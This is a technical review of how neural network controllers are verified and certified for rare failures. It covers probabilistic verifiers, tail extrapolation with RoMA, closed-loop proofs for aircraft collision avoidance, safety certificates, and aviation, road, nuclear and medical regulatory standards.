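PV ran on an ordinary desktop processor. For two of the three networks, its guaranteed upper limit after ten seconds was lower than the limit that the sampling method ε-ProVe reached in about a minute, and ε-ProVe's limit holds only with 99.9% confidence. But after an hour, the uncertainty in PV's result was still 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. No method could have shown a rate of 10^-9 for these networks, because they break the rule on 0.15% to 2.2% of uniformly distributed inputs.

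The number of inputs limits PV more than network size does. On networks that predict income from census data, PV needed less than 30 minutes with seven inputs and more than an hour with eight. With four inputs, its running time barely changed for networks of up to 10,000 neurons. Boetius and colleagues caution, however, that the larger networks did not need their extra capacity for this task. They also leave rounding errors in the probabilities to future work.

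Wang and Tsiotras (2025), in *BaB-prob*, split on neurons instead of inputs, using the sign of the number entering each ReLU. The table shows the share of instances that PV and the better of two BaB-prob versions decided within 120 seconds, on benchmarks from the 2025 verification contest:

| Benchmark | Inputs | PV | BaB-prob |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 92% | 48% |
| Sentence classification | 30 | 42% | 99.8% |
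| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 400 to 800 | 94% | 97% |
| CIFAR-100 images | 3,072 | 7% | 57% |

Splitting on neurons therefore makes the approach usable for images, but the image tasks are much easier than certifying a braking system. Each task is to check whether a network keeps the desired answer with at least 95% probability when small random noise is added to a single input. The pieces are also no longer boxes, so their probabilities have no simple formula. Wang and Tsiotras estimate them by sampling and report more than 99.99% confidence for nearly all the verdicts. Sampling reintroduces δ and the difficulty of measuring tiny probabilities.

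The probabilistic hulls of Li and colleagues give guaranteed limits on the failure rate for normally distributed inputs. On nine ACAS Xu networks, the method took between 47 seconds and about six and a half minutes with parallel computing, and left between 1.5% and 7.6% of the probability undecided. On rocket-landing controllers with nine inputs, it took at most 34 seconds but left between 8% and 65% undecided.

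Some of this imprecision was deliberate. Li and colleagues stopped splitting pieces with a probability below 10^-5 for ACAS Xu and 10^-3 for the rocket lander. They also suggest replacing the unbounded input space with a region that contains more than 99.999% of the probability. Leaving out 0.001% makes little difference when the limit is 2%, but it is 10,000 times larger than a limit of 10^-9. Computing very low rates would require much finer settings, and none of these experiments shows how long that would take on a network of practical size.

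### Extrapolating the tail

If outliers are too rare to sample and the network has too many inputs for branch and bound, an engineer can fit a curve to ordinary outputs and extrapolate. *RoMA* (2021), short for Robustness Measurement and Assessment, does this for classifiers. It estimates how often random changes to an input lead to a confident wrong answer:

1. It changes the input at random many times, within a set limit.
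2. For each changed input, it records the highest confidence the network gives to any wrong class.
3. It uses the Anderson–Darling test to check whether these scores follow a normal distribution. If they don't, it applies a Box–Cox transformation, which raises the scores to a suitable power, and tests them again.
4. If the scores pass, it uses the fitted normal curve to calculate the probability of a score above the chosen threshold. Otherwise, it stops and reports a failure.

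The method can produce tiny probabilities from a modest number of samples. On a normal curve, 10^-9 of values are more than six standard deviations above the mean, and 5.6 × 10^-14 are more than about 7.4 above it. If 1,000 scores have a mean of 0.1 and a standard deviation of 0.05, the method would give a probability of about 10^-9 for a score above 0.4.

The Anderson–Darling test can only detect departures from normality that appear in the sample, so it cannot guarantee that the result is sound, although *RoMA* claims it does. Suppose one input in 100,000 triggers a fault that produces a very high score. A sample of 1,000 would miss the fault 99% of the time, and the other scores could fit a normal curve. The method would then report a failure rate of 10^-9 when the true rate is 10^-5.

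The two-input example shows that a fit can be fairly accurate in the middle and useless in the tail. With uniform inputs, the output has a mean of 0.833 and a standard deviation of 0.471. A normal curve with those values puts 2.0% of outputs above 1.8 and 0.7% above 2, while the true figures are 1.5% and zero. Both errors are below one percentage point. But the limit that 10^-9 of outputs exceed is 1.99995, and the normal curve puts it at 3.66.

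The curve overestimates the failure rate here because the real outputs never exceed 2. It would underestimate the rate if large outputs were more common than a normal curve implies. With enough samples, the Anderson–Darling test would reject this fit, because the output's distribution starts and ends abruptly.

### A rate set by an authority and certified by a test

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, April 2026) proposes using RoMA to regulate AI in two stages. First, an authority publicly fixes the acceptable failure probability and the range of input changes that the system must withstand. The developer then uses RoMA, or its extension gRoMA, to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate. The system passes if the bound is no higher than the authority's limit.

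Levy and Perl compare the authority's choice to setting a speed limit. Publishing the number in advance prevents a developer from adjusting it to fit the results, and regulators can repeat the test after each update without seeing the network's weights.

Levy and Perl cite a comparison with exact counts on 300-neuron ACAS Xu networks as evidence that the second stage works. RoMA's probabilities differed from the exact ones by less than 1%. RoMA took under 16 minutes, whereas exact counting took hours and timed out after a day on slightly larger networks. RoMA's estimates were also close in two cases where the scores had failed the test for normality. It estimated that a language model would withstand 94.44% and 93.94% of typing errors in text, and the true figures were 94.61% and 93.84%.

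These results support using RoMA to estimate failure rates of a few percent, but they are not evidence that it can estimate a rate of 10^-9. If an estimate can be wrong by one percentage point, a reported rate of 10^-9 is compatible with a true rate of 1%, which is 10 million times higher. Even the second typing-error estimate was too optimistic by 0.1 percentage points, or a million times 10^-9. A relative error of 1% would be negligible, but comparisons at around 6% don't show that RoMA is that accurate at 10^-9.

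A more relevant comparison could be made on small networks. Researchers could raise the threshold until the computed failure rate was 10^-9, then check whether RoMA's estimate was within a factor of two. Success on several networks would be some evidence for the extrapolation, although larger networks could have differently shaped tails.

Levy and Perl illustrate their proposal with an automatic emergency braking system and a limit of 10^-9 failures per operating hour. They divide this limit among glare, a scratched lens and sensor noise, weighting each by how often it occurs. They describe a procedure but report no measured failure rate. They also compare the hourly limit directly with the probability that a changed image causes a wrong answer. At five images a second, a probability of 10^-9 per image would allow 18,000 times as many failures per hour as intended.

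The required sample size is also a problem. gRoMA averages the results for many randomly chosen images and adds a margin from Hoeffding's inequality. Reducing that margin to 10^-9 with 99% confidence takes about 2.3 × 10^18 images, even if the measured failure rate is zero, and testing them at a million images a second would take about 73,000 years. The zero-failure test needs only 4.6 billion samples for the same rate and confidence. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative and that random sampling can miss a narrow region of catastrophic failures.

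If the scores are not normally distributed, the paper suggests narrowing the range of input changes until they pass a normality test, and stating clearly what the certificate does not cover. The certificate could then cover only the conditions in which the statistics work, but the car still has to brake in the others. Its alternative, exact counting, is feasible only for small networks.

But the first stage does not depend on RoMA. An authority could set a maximum rate and accept any valid method of showing that a system meets it. For a limit of one outlier in 10,000 outputs, 30,000 independent samples without an outlier would be enough for 95% confidence, with no assumption about the shape of the tail.

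## How much harm a single outlier does

When a test has shown that at most one output in 10,000 is an outlier, how dangerous those outliers are depends on what the rest of the system does with them. Some engineers therefore want the requirement to cover what the whole system does over time, such as keeping two aircraft apart, rather than each output.

The example network exceeds 1.8 on 1.5% of its inputs. If a system runs it on 100 independent inputs, the chance of at least one outlier is 1 − 0.985^100, or 78%. Reducing that chance to 1% would require an outlier rate of about 0.01%. The reduction is worthwhile only if a single outlier in a run does some harm.

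### Errors that fade and errors that grow

A person who sees a surprising number on a glucose meter can repeat the test before acting on it. But if a glucose monitor controls an insulin pump directly, a falsely high reading can make the pump deliver insulin that nobody can remove.

Software can do some of the person's checking. A common filter passes on the median of the last three outputs, which is an outlier only if at least two of the three are. If outliers are independent and make up 1.5% of outputs, at least two of three are outliers 0.07% of the time, and about 4% of 100-step runs contain a median that is an outlier.

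The filter works only while outliers stay isolated. In a feedback system, each output affects the next input, so one outlier can lead to another. Suppose each outlier pushes the example system into the corner where both inputs exceed 0.8 and 37.5% of outputs are outliers. Starting from a normal input, three outliers in a row are then 625 times as likely as they would be with independent inputs, and the median filter lets them through.

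What happens to a single error depends on the system around the network. Let x be a vehicle's distance from the centre of its lane, and suppose that each control step changes it to

x_(t+1) = a·x_t + e_t,

where e_t is the effect of the network's error. If a = 0.8, one error of 1 metre shrinks to 0.11 metres after ten steps. If a = 1.1, it grows to 2.6 metres after ten steps and 117 metres after 50.

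Small errors can also add up. Suppose every error is 0.1 metres, the largest allowed, and in the same direction. With a = 1, the vehicle is 10 metres off after 100 steps. With a = 0.8, the offset never exceeds 0.1 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 0.5 metres.

An engineer can also run this calculation backwards to find how much error is acceptable. If the lane leaves half a metre of room and a = 0.8, the network may be wrong by up to 0.1 metres at every step. Wang, Huang and colleagues describe both directions in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, for networks that estimate a vehicle's state from images. In the first, the engineer bounds the network's error and then checks every path the vehicle could take with errors within that bound. In the second, the engineer looks for the largest error the controller can tolerate, which gives a reason for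 choosing one permitted range over another. Their method for the first direction assumes that the network is exactly right on undisturbed images, because bounding its ordinary error is generally very hard.

### Proving that aircraft stay apart

Closed-loop verification checks a network together with a model of the system it controls. In 2019 Julian and Mykel Kochenderfer of Stanford University did this for VerticalCAS, a set of nine small networks that advise a pilot to climb or descend. A near mid-air collision here means less than 100 feet of vertical and 500 feet of horizontal separation. The method has four steps:

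1. Divide all encounters into 653,600 cells, each covering a small range of relative altitudes, climb rates and times until the aircraft lose horizontal separation.
2. Use a verifier to find every advisory that the networks could give anywhere in each cell.
3. For each of those advisories, and every acceleration within set limits, work out which cells the aircraft could be in one second later.
4. Repeat step 3 until the reachable cells include a near collision or stop changing.

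If the set of reachable cells stops changing and contains no near collision, none can ever happen under the model. The proof succeeded for an intruder in level flight. The verifier needed 5.5 processor-hours for step 2.

The networks gave the same advisory as the table they replaced 94.9% of the time. If each advisory in flight had an independent 5.1% chance of differing from the table's, 88% of 40-second encounters would contain at least one disagreement. The proof shows that none of these disagreements leads to a near collision if the pilot and aircraft behave as modelled.

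The result depends heavily on how closely pilots follow the advised acceleration. If they follow it exactly, the aircraft are at least 390 feet apart vertically when horizontal separation runs out. Allowing accelerations to vary by 5 feet per second squared in either direction reduced this minimum to 101 feet, and at 6 the proof failed. The failure doesn't show that a collision is possible, because the method assumes that any advisory found in a cell could be issued anywhere in that cell.

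The proof also failed when pilots could take up to three seconds to respond. If the intruder is slightly above, the network advises a descent. A pilot still following an earlier advisory to climb may pass above the intruder. The network then reverses its advice, and the reversals can continue until the aircraft meet. The sequence is dangerous even though each advisory is sensible when it is issued. Adding a rule that blocks a second reversal restored the proof without changing the networks.

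Julian and Kochenderfer also proved safety for HorizontalCAS, the turn-advising system that the Safety Nets study later used, at fixed speeds of 200 and 185 feet per second. They could not prove it when they allowed for 5% errors in position measurements or when the intruder was as fast as the other aircraft.

### Bounding the probability of a near collision

A method that checks only whether a near collision is possible treats an extremely unlikely series of accelerations the same as a common one. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021) kept the cells and the verifier but gave each acceleration a probability, so that they could calculate how likely a near collision was.

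The calculation works backwards from the near collisions, whose cells get a probability of 1. Suppose an advisory leads to one of three accelerations, with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Each acceleration could take the aircraft into several cells, and the method uses the most dangerous of them. If those have collision probabilities of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.10, the advisory gets

0.5 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.031.

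If the network could give another advisory somewhere in the same cell, and that advisory's risk comes to 0.05, the whole cell gets 0.05. Both choices can only overestimate the risk, so the result is a sound upper bound.

It can also be a useless one. On a simplified version with an intruder descending at 90 feet per second, the first bound was 1, the largest value a probability can have. Katz and colleagues then split the cells from which the possible next cells differed most in risk:

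| Cells | Bound on the probability of a near collision |
|---|---|
| 340,000 | 1.0 |
| 2.3 million | 0.372 |
| 8.9 million | 0.0305 |
| 12 million | 0.0268 |

The last row also includes splits where different advisories carried different risks. The full problem took about ten days on nine processor cores. The probability of a near collision is below 0.0473 for aircraft in level flight 40 seconds before they lose horizontal separation, and below 0.0605 over all starting states at 40 seconds.

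These figures assume a harsh pilot model, in which pilots respond one second late and accelerate in the wrong direction 20% of the time. Under the same model, the original table had only slightly lower probabilities than the networks, and 1,000 simulations from each of various starting points gave a similar pattern. Most of the risk therefore seems to come from the assumed pilots and aircraft, not from the network's departures from the table. The figures are probabilities per encounter, so they can't be compared with aviation's hourly limits without knowing how often such encounters occur.

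### The prototype that steered into the intruder's path

In 2022, Bak and Tran reached the opposite conclusion about the early ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on turns. The backward search described earlier usually found a collision course in under a minute.

In one case, the aircraft is slow and the intruder is fast. The network orders a turn as soon as the intruder comes within range, about 60,000 feet, but the aircraft cannot get out of the way in time. A longer range might fix that. In a more worrying case, the intruder approaches from behind and the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path, but the network turns it back into that path.

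A third collision follows a sudden switch from "weak left" to "strong right" a few seconds before impact. At that moment the intruder passes directly behind the aircraft, and the angle given to the network jumps from −180 to 180 degrees even though the geometry hardly changes. Bak and Tran consider this jump a strong candidate for the root cause.

The two groups' results differ partly because HorizontalCAS had fixed speeds. When Bak and Tran fixed both aircraft's speeds at the same values as HorizontalCAS and rounded the inputs to a grid, they proved the ACAS Xu networks safe in about a minute. They also proved the rounded version safe for any intruder speed in the operating range if the aircraft using the system flies at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. With that aircraft flying at 964 feet per second, they found a near collision in the original, unrounded system.

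Random simulation rarely finds these cases. When both aircraft stayed at the same altitude, an average of 17 encounters per batch of 1.5 million ended in a near collision, or about one in 88,000. When the altitude gap was closing, the average was 0.07 per batch, or about one in 21 million. None of the 150 million simulations with a closing altitude gap produced a near collision with the aircraft flying faster than 343 feet per second.

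### Where the requirement belongs

These studies weaken the case for a strict guarantee on each output. Katz and colleagues report that a verifier had already proved several sensible properties of the ACAS Xu prototype, such as always issuing an alert when an intruder is directly ahead. The system can still cause a collision even though such proofs are correct, because the missing requirement is about a sequence of advisories, and no list of limits on single outputs is guaranteed to include it.

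A small tolerated fraction of outliers is no better a measure of safety. The VerticalCAS networks would fail any test that allowed only 2% of advisories to differ from the table, yet they are provably safe under the stated model. The ACAS Xu prototype would pass a test that allowed near collisions in one of 10,000 random encounters, although it creates a new danger in some encounters. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many collisions it prevents. Regulators who compare total near collisions with and without the system would count the trade as a success.

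Both criteria can apply to whole runs instead of single outputs. A strict version requires that no encounter in the domain ends in a near collision, while a statistical version allows at most a fraction ε of encounters to do so. Both versions need a model of everything around the network. A supplier can test a braking network's outputs without knowing which car will use it, but cannot show that the car stops in time without accounting for its brakes, tyres and control software. If the model of the pilot is wrong, a proof about whole runs may not hold in service, even though a proof about single outputs still does.

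An output limit is therefore best used as one step in a larger argument, with the limit derived from what the system can withstand. If nobody has derived it that way, a strict proof of the limit is worth much less than it appears.

### What closed-loop verifiers can prove now

ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition, includes a category for systems controlled by neural networks. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools that attempted 12 benchmarks, including a cruise control, a quadrotor and a docking spacecraft. The benchmarks were the same as in 2025, and the outcomes were essentially unchanged. No controller had more than 1,000 neurons or 12 inputs, whereas verifiers that check a network on its own have handled 138 million parameters, but only for tiny changes to an image.

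One benchmark uses VerticalCAS. The intruder starts 129 to 133 feet below the aircraft, which is descending, and the altitude gap has to stay above 100 feet for ten seconds. Two tools, CORA and CROWN-Reach, tried two simplified pilots and agreed on every result:

| Initial descent, feet per second | Pilot picks the middle acceleration | Pilot picks the worst acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | proved | proved |
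| 22.5 | proved | violated |
| 25.5 | violated | violated |
| 28.5 | violated | violated |

The aircraft are still at least 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation when the test ends, so the violations are not collisions. At the two faster descents, the violations result from the starting conditions rather than an outlier, because no network could have passed. An aircraft that starts 129 feet above the intruder, descending at 25.5 feet per second, is only 99.5 feet above it after two seconds, even if it immediately pulls up at 10.7 feet per second squared, a third of the acceleration of gravity and the most the benchmark allows.

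Results also depend on how the tool models the controller. Three tools proved that a network brings a pendulum into its permitted range within half a second when the controller updates 20 times a second. A fourth, immrax, can only model a controller that responds continuously, and under that assumption the same network misses the deadline.

Closed-loop proofs lag behind because each step's bound becomes the next step's input, so any looseness accumulates. Suppose the possible states form a square that turns by 45 degrees at every step, and the tool encloses each result in an upright box. The box gets wider by a factor of √2 per step, so after ten steps it is 32 times as wide as the true set, which hasn't grown.

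*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) reduces this problem by treating all the time steps as one long network. Its tool, CLIPPER, tracks how later states depend on the starting state and applies branch and bound to the whole chain. It can split the possible states in the middle of a run as well as at the start. With the same number of pieces, doing both gave final bounds 1.4 to 1.7 times tighter on two benchmarks than splitting only at the start.

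In a version of the 2025 competition's benchmarks where time advances in fixed steps, eight of the 12 requirements hold, and CLIPPER proved six of them. No other tool in the comparison proved one that CLIPPER missed. On a model of a small vehicle, CLIPPER took 79 seconds. Its two closest predecessors took 66 minutes and four and a half hours, while CORA took 13 seconds. No tool proved the quadrotor or the docking spacecraft safe. In the 2026 competition, which models continuous time, CORA proved the quadrotor safe in 33 seconds, but no tool solved the docking problem.

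### Replacing a condition on runs with one on states

A safety certificate is a function h of the system's state that removes the need to follow runs step by step. Every state where h is at least zero is allowed, and wherever h equals zero, some available control keeps h from falling. A system that starts with h at or above zero can therefore stay safe forever.

Take a car that approaches a wall at v metres per second from d metres away and can brake at 10 metres per second squared. It needs v²/20 metres to stop, so a certificate is

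h = d − v²/20.

Under full braking, d and v²/20 both shrink at a rate of v, so h stays constant and the car stops in time. A safety filter lets a neural network drive while h is positive and brakes when h reaches zero. In practice it has to brake slightly earlier, because software acts at intervals. The certificate also shows which outliers matter. At 20 m/s and 50 metres from the wall, h is 30 and a brief burst of throttle does no harm. At 20 metres, h is zero and the filter overrides the same command.

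Few systems have such a simple formula. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, a tutorial by Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), recommends learned certificates for systems with many state variables. An engineer trains a neural network to act as h, typically by sampling states and penalising violations of the conditions. Even if the average penalty is low, the conditions can fail in some states. One of the methods may not produce a valid certificate even with perfect training, because it gives distant dangers less weight than immediate ones, and the theory guarantees a certificate only without that discount. The tutorial's example, a vehicle on a race track, uses a small discount.

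A learned certificate therefore needs checking after training, again by either proof or sampling. A proof has to cover every state where h is zero, which takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables. If a test of 299 random states on that boundary finds no violation, the zero-failure formula gives 95% confidence that at most 1% of the boundary is faulty. But if 1% is faulty and the car reaches the boundary 100 times at independent random points, it has a 63% chance of meeting at least one faulty state. The driving network may also push the car towards the same part of the boundary every time.

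Engineers can instead sample whole simulated drives. If 299 independent drives end without a crash, they can be 95% confident that at most 1% of drives from the same distribution would crash, even if the certificate is flawed. This result applies only to the driving network they tested, whereas a proved certificate remains valid after they retrain the network, because the filter keeps the car safe whatever the network commands.

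## Which standard regulators apply in aviation, road transport, nuclear power and medicine

Regulators in these four domains set most of their numerical limits for a whole system, such as an aircraft function, a car, a reactor in an accident or a finished glucose monitor. Most of these limits are statistical, and they apply whatever technology the system uses. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written detailed guidance for neural networks themselves, but it sets no maximum outlier rate.

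### Failure rates in aviation

EASA's certification guidance for large aeroplanes, AMC 25.1309, ties the permitted rate of a failure to how severe its effect is. Developers also assign each function a development assurance level, with A the strictest.

| Severity | Typical effect | Highest rate per flight hour | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | slightly more work for the crew | 10^-3 | D |
| Major | much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 10^-5 | C |
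| Hazardous | serious or fatal injuries to a few occupants | 10^-7 | B |
| Catastrophic | multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10^-9 | A |

There is also a strict element. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

Engineers don't apply these rates to software. EASA's concept paper *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications* (Issue 02, 2024) explains that safety assessments treat only hardware as failing at random. Software developers instead follow a prescribed process for writing, reviewing and testing the code, which is more demanding at higher levels. This process doesn't require three billion hours of testing, but it also doesn't produce a measured failure rate for the code.

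A process of this kind relies on tracing each piece of code to a requirement, which is impossible for a network's weights. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, EASA therefore wants a cautious estimate of how often each type of failure occurs, based on the network's measured performance. Ordinary software is not held to such a statistical criterion. EASA acknowledges that connecting probabilities in machine learning with safety analysis is difficult and needs more research.

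### EASA's guidance for neural networks

The concept paper is not binding, but EASA can refer to it in individual certification projects. It covers systems that assist people or work alongside them. The overall standard is comparative: the risk should be no higher than with an equivalent traditional system. EASA suggests a way to get from test results to safety requirements, which in outline runs as follows:

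1. Define the network's inputs and outputs, and list the ways it can fail.
2. Choose performance measures that reflect the hazard, and set thresholds for them.
3. Convert the measured performance into a probability for each type of failure.
4. Add a margin, because the network may perform worse in service than in development.
5. Work out how the software that processes the network's output changes those probabilities.
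6. Find the conditions in which errors are largest, then restrict operation or change the design.

The margin in step 4 comes from a generalisation bound, which limits the gap between the error rate in development and the one in service. EASA gives a classical formula for it. With confidence 1 − δ, the gap is below

g = √((d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)) / n),

where n is the number of training examples and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the functions are that a type of network can represent. For ReLU networks, d is usually at least comparable to the number of weights. With d = 13,000, roughly the size of an ACAS Xu network, a million training examples give a margin of 26 percentage points at 95% confidence. Reducing it to one point would take about 1.6 billion examples.

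EASA acknowledges that such bounds are often too loose for neural networks and suggests using a separate test set instead. By Hoeffding's inequality, 15,000 independent test samples give a margin of one percentage point at 95% confidence, regardless of the network's size.

Even a one-point margin is very large compared with the hourly limits. Dalla Corte's proposed 5% exceedance rate for "major" failures would allow 900 outliers an hour from a network that runs five times a second. If each outlier counted separately, the rest of the system would have to prevent all but one in 90 million of them from causing a major failure in order to meet the limit of 10^-5 per hour. Step 5 would then provide most of the safety, rather than the network.

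Some of EASA's other objectives are closer to a strict guarantee. Developers should verify that disturbances such as sensor noise do not destabilise the output anywhere in the operational design domain. But EASA expects them to verify this with test cases, including edge and corner cases, and to evaluate performance for every pair of operating parameters. If six parameters are each divided into ten bands, there are 1,500 pairs of bands but a million full combinations. Testing every pair could therefore miss a fault that appears only at night, in snow and on a short runway.

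EASA has also suggested dividing the domain into multidimensional boxes to look for gaps. According to *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-based Systems* (2026), producing the evidence of completeness that EASA wants is a significant engineering hurdle when the domain has many parameters.

The concept paper describes formal methods as promising for checking robustness but limited to local evaluations, meaning small regions around particular inputs. That is fair for networks that process camera images, but it understates what verifiers can do for networks with only a few inputs, since Julian and Kochenderfer had covered every encounter in their model by 2019.

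EASA also expects that developers will need formal methods, or something similar, to show that a network keeps its properties when they convert it to run on aircraft hardware. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), a joint study by EASA and the avionics company Daedalean, treats this as a fundamental requirement.

EASA allows developers of surrogate models to take all their test data from the reference model, but requires them to document how accurate the reference model is and to address the extra uncertainty the surrogate introduces.

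Under the guidance, developers should also build in monitors outside the network that check whether its inputs and outputs are within specified limits. If they can't fully meet the objectives for the network itself, they may need a monitor that switches to a traditional backup.

### The ceiling on severity

Under Issue 02, EASA will initially accept no airborne machine-learning component at level A or B, the levels for catastrophic and hazardous failures. It cites limited experience in service and the lack of accepted methods for meeting some objectives at those levels. Developers also may not lower the level of an item inside a machine-learning component, although they sometimes can in other systems if independent items back each other up.

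The limit is tighter for air traffic control software. It excludes ground assurance level 3, which EASA's comparison table places alongside airborne level C.

In June 2026, EASA published a proposed Issue 03. Its announcement lists reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and advanced automation as additions and mentions no change to the ceiling (EASA, 2026). Dalla Corte's 2026 thesis also treats "major" as the worst class that current guidance allows. EASA has said it will revisit the ceiling as experience grows.

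So no aviation developer can yet get a network accepted at level A under this guidance, however good the test or proof. The debate over whether anyone can demonstrate 10^-9 concerns future systems.

### A tiered limit for navigation

Aviation has long used a tiered criterion for position errors. Under required navigation performance (RNP), each route or procedure has a number that states the accuracy it needs. The *Performance-based Navigation Manual* of the International Civil Aviation Organization sets two conditions for RNP 1:

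- The aircraft's sideways error must be at most 1 nautical mile for at least 95% of the flight time.
- The navigation system, alone or with the pilot, must raise an alert if the probability of an error above 2 nautical miles exceeds 10^-5.

Errors can exceed the inner limit for three minutes per hour. The outer limit, often called the containment limit, is also statistical and depends on a monitor.

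For normally distributed errors, the outer limit is harder to meet. If exactly 95% of errors are within 1 nautical mile, about 0.009% exceed 2 nautical miles, which is nine times the permitted share. To meet both limits, the system must keep 95% of its errors within about 0.89 nautical miles.

The limits cover the total error, including how far the pilot or autopilot strays from the route. An engineer can derive from them a limit for a network that estimates position. If the position and steering errors are independent and normally distributed, and the steering error has a standard deviation of 0.4 nautical miles, the network's error can have a standard deviation of at most about 0.21 nautical miles. This calculation assumes that the errors follow a normal distribution even in the tails.

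### Where the aviation rules stand

EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They cover AI assurance, human factors and ethics in general terms. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September 2026 that the comment period had closed in March and that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will adapt the rules to individual areas of aviation.

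EASA plans to start with soft law, such as detailed specifications, according to *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* by de Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart. In a September 2026 conference paper, EASA states that AI cannot lower safety expectations, and that the amount of evidence should depend on the risk and on how far people rely on the system.

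The industry standard is also unfinished. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE is writing ED-324, which SAE will publish as ARP6983. Slides from August 2025 by SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave a target of June 2026. EUROCAE now lists it as a draft due on 31 December 2026, a status that *Dependable AI-Assisted Engineering* (2026) also recorded on 2 October.

The first version will focus on supervised learning that ends before the network enters service. De Cacqueray and colleagues applied the draft process to a hypothetical network that locates a receiving aircraft in camera images during aerial refuelling. They assigned the network level D. Their performance requirement is a minimum average precision, whose value they left as a placeholder. The precision is averaged over several standards for how well the predicted box must overlap the true one, so the requirement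 does not limit the worst error.

Their data requirements also prescribe the input distribution. Cloudy mornings, sunny mornings, cloudy afternoons and sunny afternoons each make up a quarter of the main test set. The measured failure rate would be too low for an air base where the conditions the network handles worst are more common than in the test set.

The United States has no settled method either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), the final report of a three-year research project, describes continuing uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence.

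### Standards for road vehicles

Carmakers work with three main standards, which Critical Systems Labs, a safety consultancy, distinguishes by the questions they address:

- **ISO 26262** concerns whether engineers have implemented the specified function correctly. Its target for the highest integrity level is fewer than 10^-8 dangerous random hardware failures per hour. As in aviation, software has to follow a process and has no target rate.
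- **ISO 21448** concerns whether the specified function is safe enough even when nothing breaks, for instance when low sun blinds a working camera. The manufacturer sets its own acceptance criterion and has to justify it.
- **ISO/PAS 8800**, published in 2024, concerns whether people can trust the decisions of an AI system. It states that detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk are not possible, and has developers build a safety argument for each project.

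Only ISO/PAS 8800 deals specifically with AI, and none of the three standards sets a maximum outlier rate for a network. A developer could use a strict proof, a statistical test or both in the safety argument.

Regulators do set some numerical pass criteria for whole vehicles. Under UN Regulation 152, on automatic emergency braking in cars, testers run each scenario twice, and a third time if one of those runs fails. A car needs two successes to pass the scenario. Across all car-to-car scenarios, at most 10% of runs may fail. A car that fails one run in ten at random would pass any single scenario 97% of the time, so the overall cap is the stricter condition. The scenarios are planned and run on a test track, and are not a random sample of traffic.

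For fully automated vehicles, EU Regulation 2022/1426 suggests 10^-7 deaths per hour of operation as an indicative criterion, although manufacturers may justify another. Showing with 95% confidence that vehicles meet this rate takes about 30 million hours of operation without a death.

### Waymo's average and its construction closure

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in the United States, has one of the largest records of this kind. In its own analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, its cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. At an assumed average of 20 miles per hour, those miles amount to about 13.5 million hours of driving, less than half the hours that the EU's indicative figure would require even if nobody had died.

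On 11 November 2026, California nevertheless barred Waymo's robotaxis from freeways. According to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026), several had entered a construction closure, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo says there were no collisions or injuries. It paused driverless freeway rides nationwide but continued its service on city streets.

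The two facts are compatible because driving into a closed work zone without hitting anyone doesn't change the injury-crash rate. The event still showed that the software could misjudge a situation in which the next car might hit a worker.

It also involved several cars, which matters because cars in a fleet run the same software. Suppose one human driver in 1,000 misreads any given closure, while the software misreads one closure in 1,000 but does so every time. Both have an average error rate of 0.1%. If 50 human drivers pass a closure, there is about a 5% chance that at least one drives in, whereas 50 driverless cars would all drive into the closure that the software misreads. Real cars arrive at slightly different moments and their sensors record slightly different scenes, so their errors would be less uniform, but still far from independent.

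One advantage of a shared fault is that a single update can remove it from every car, once a working fix exists. By 30 November, Waymo had issued two safety recalls, and Carscoops' *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (2026) reported that one of them had no fix yet.

California removed one part of the operating domain instead of demanding a lower average rate, as a regulator would if each set of conditions had its own limit. The case supports using an average rate to decide whether a fleet is safer than human drivers overall, while requiring that known, repeatable faults in dangerous situations be corrected whatever the average is. It doesn't support demanding a proof for every output, because nobody can yet specify all the camera images that show a closed road.

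### The 95/95 rule in nuclear power

Nuclear regulators have the most explicit statistical criterion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rule on emergency core cooling, 10 CFR 50.46, limits the temperature of the fuel cladding in a loss-of-coolant accident to 2,200 °F (about 1,204 °C). Operators who use realistic simulations must show a high probability that the temperature stays below this limit, and the commission's guidance accepts 95%. In practice, analysts show this with 95% confidence, which is where the name "95/95" and the 59 simulation runs described earlier come from.

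The rule also limits how much of the cladding may oxidise and how much hydrogen may form. An analyst needs 124 runs to derive an upper limit for each of the three quantities from the same set of runs.

The 5% applies only if the accident happens. If such an accident occurred once in 10,000 reactor-years, the cladding would exceed its limit about once in 200,000 reactor-years. The limit also leaves some margin before the fuel is badly damaged. A braking network, in contrast, is used at every stop, so applying the 95/95 rule to it would allow a bad estimate at one stop in 20.

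Regulators wrote the criterion for physics codes, and it applies to the simulated behaviour of the plant. There seems to be no public case of a regulator applying it to a neural network's outputs. A report published by the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation recommends considering the entire system before analysing the hazards of its AI component, and describes AI technology as relatively immature.

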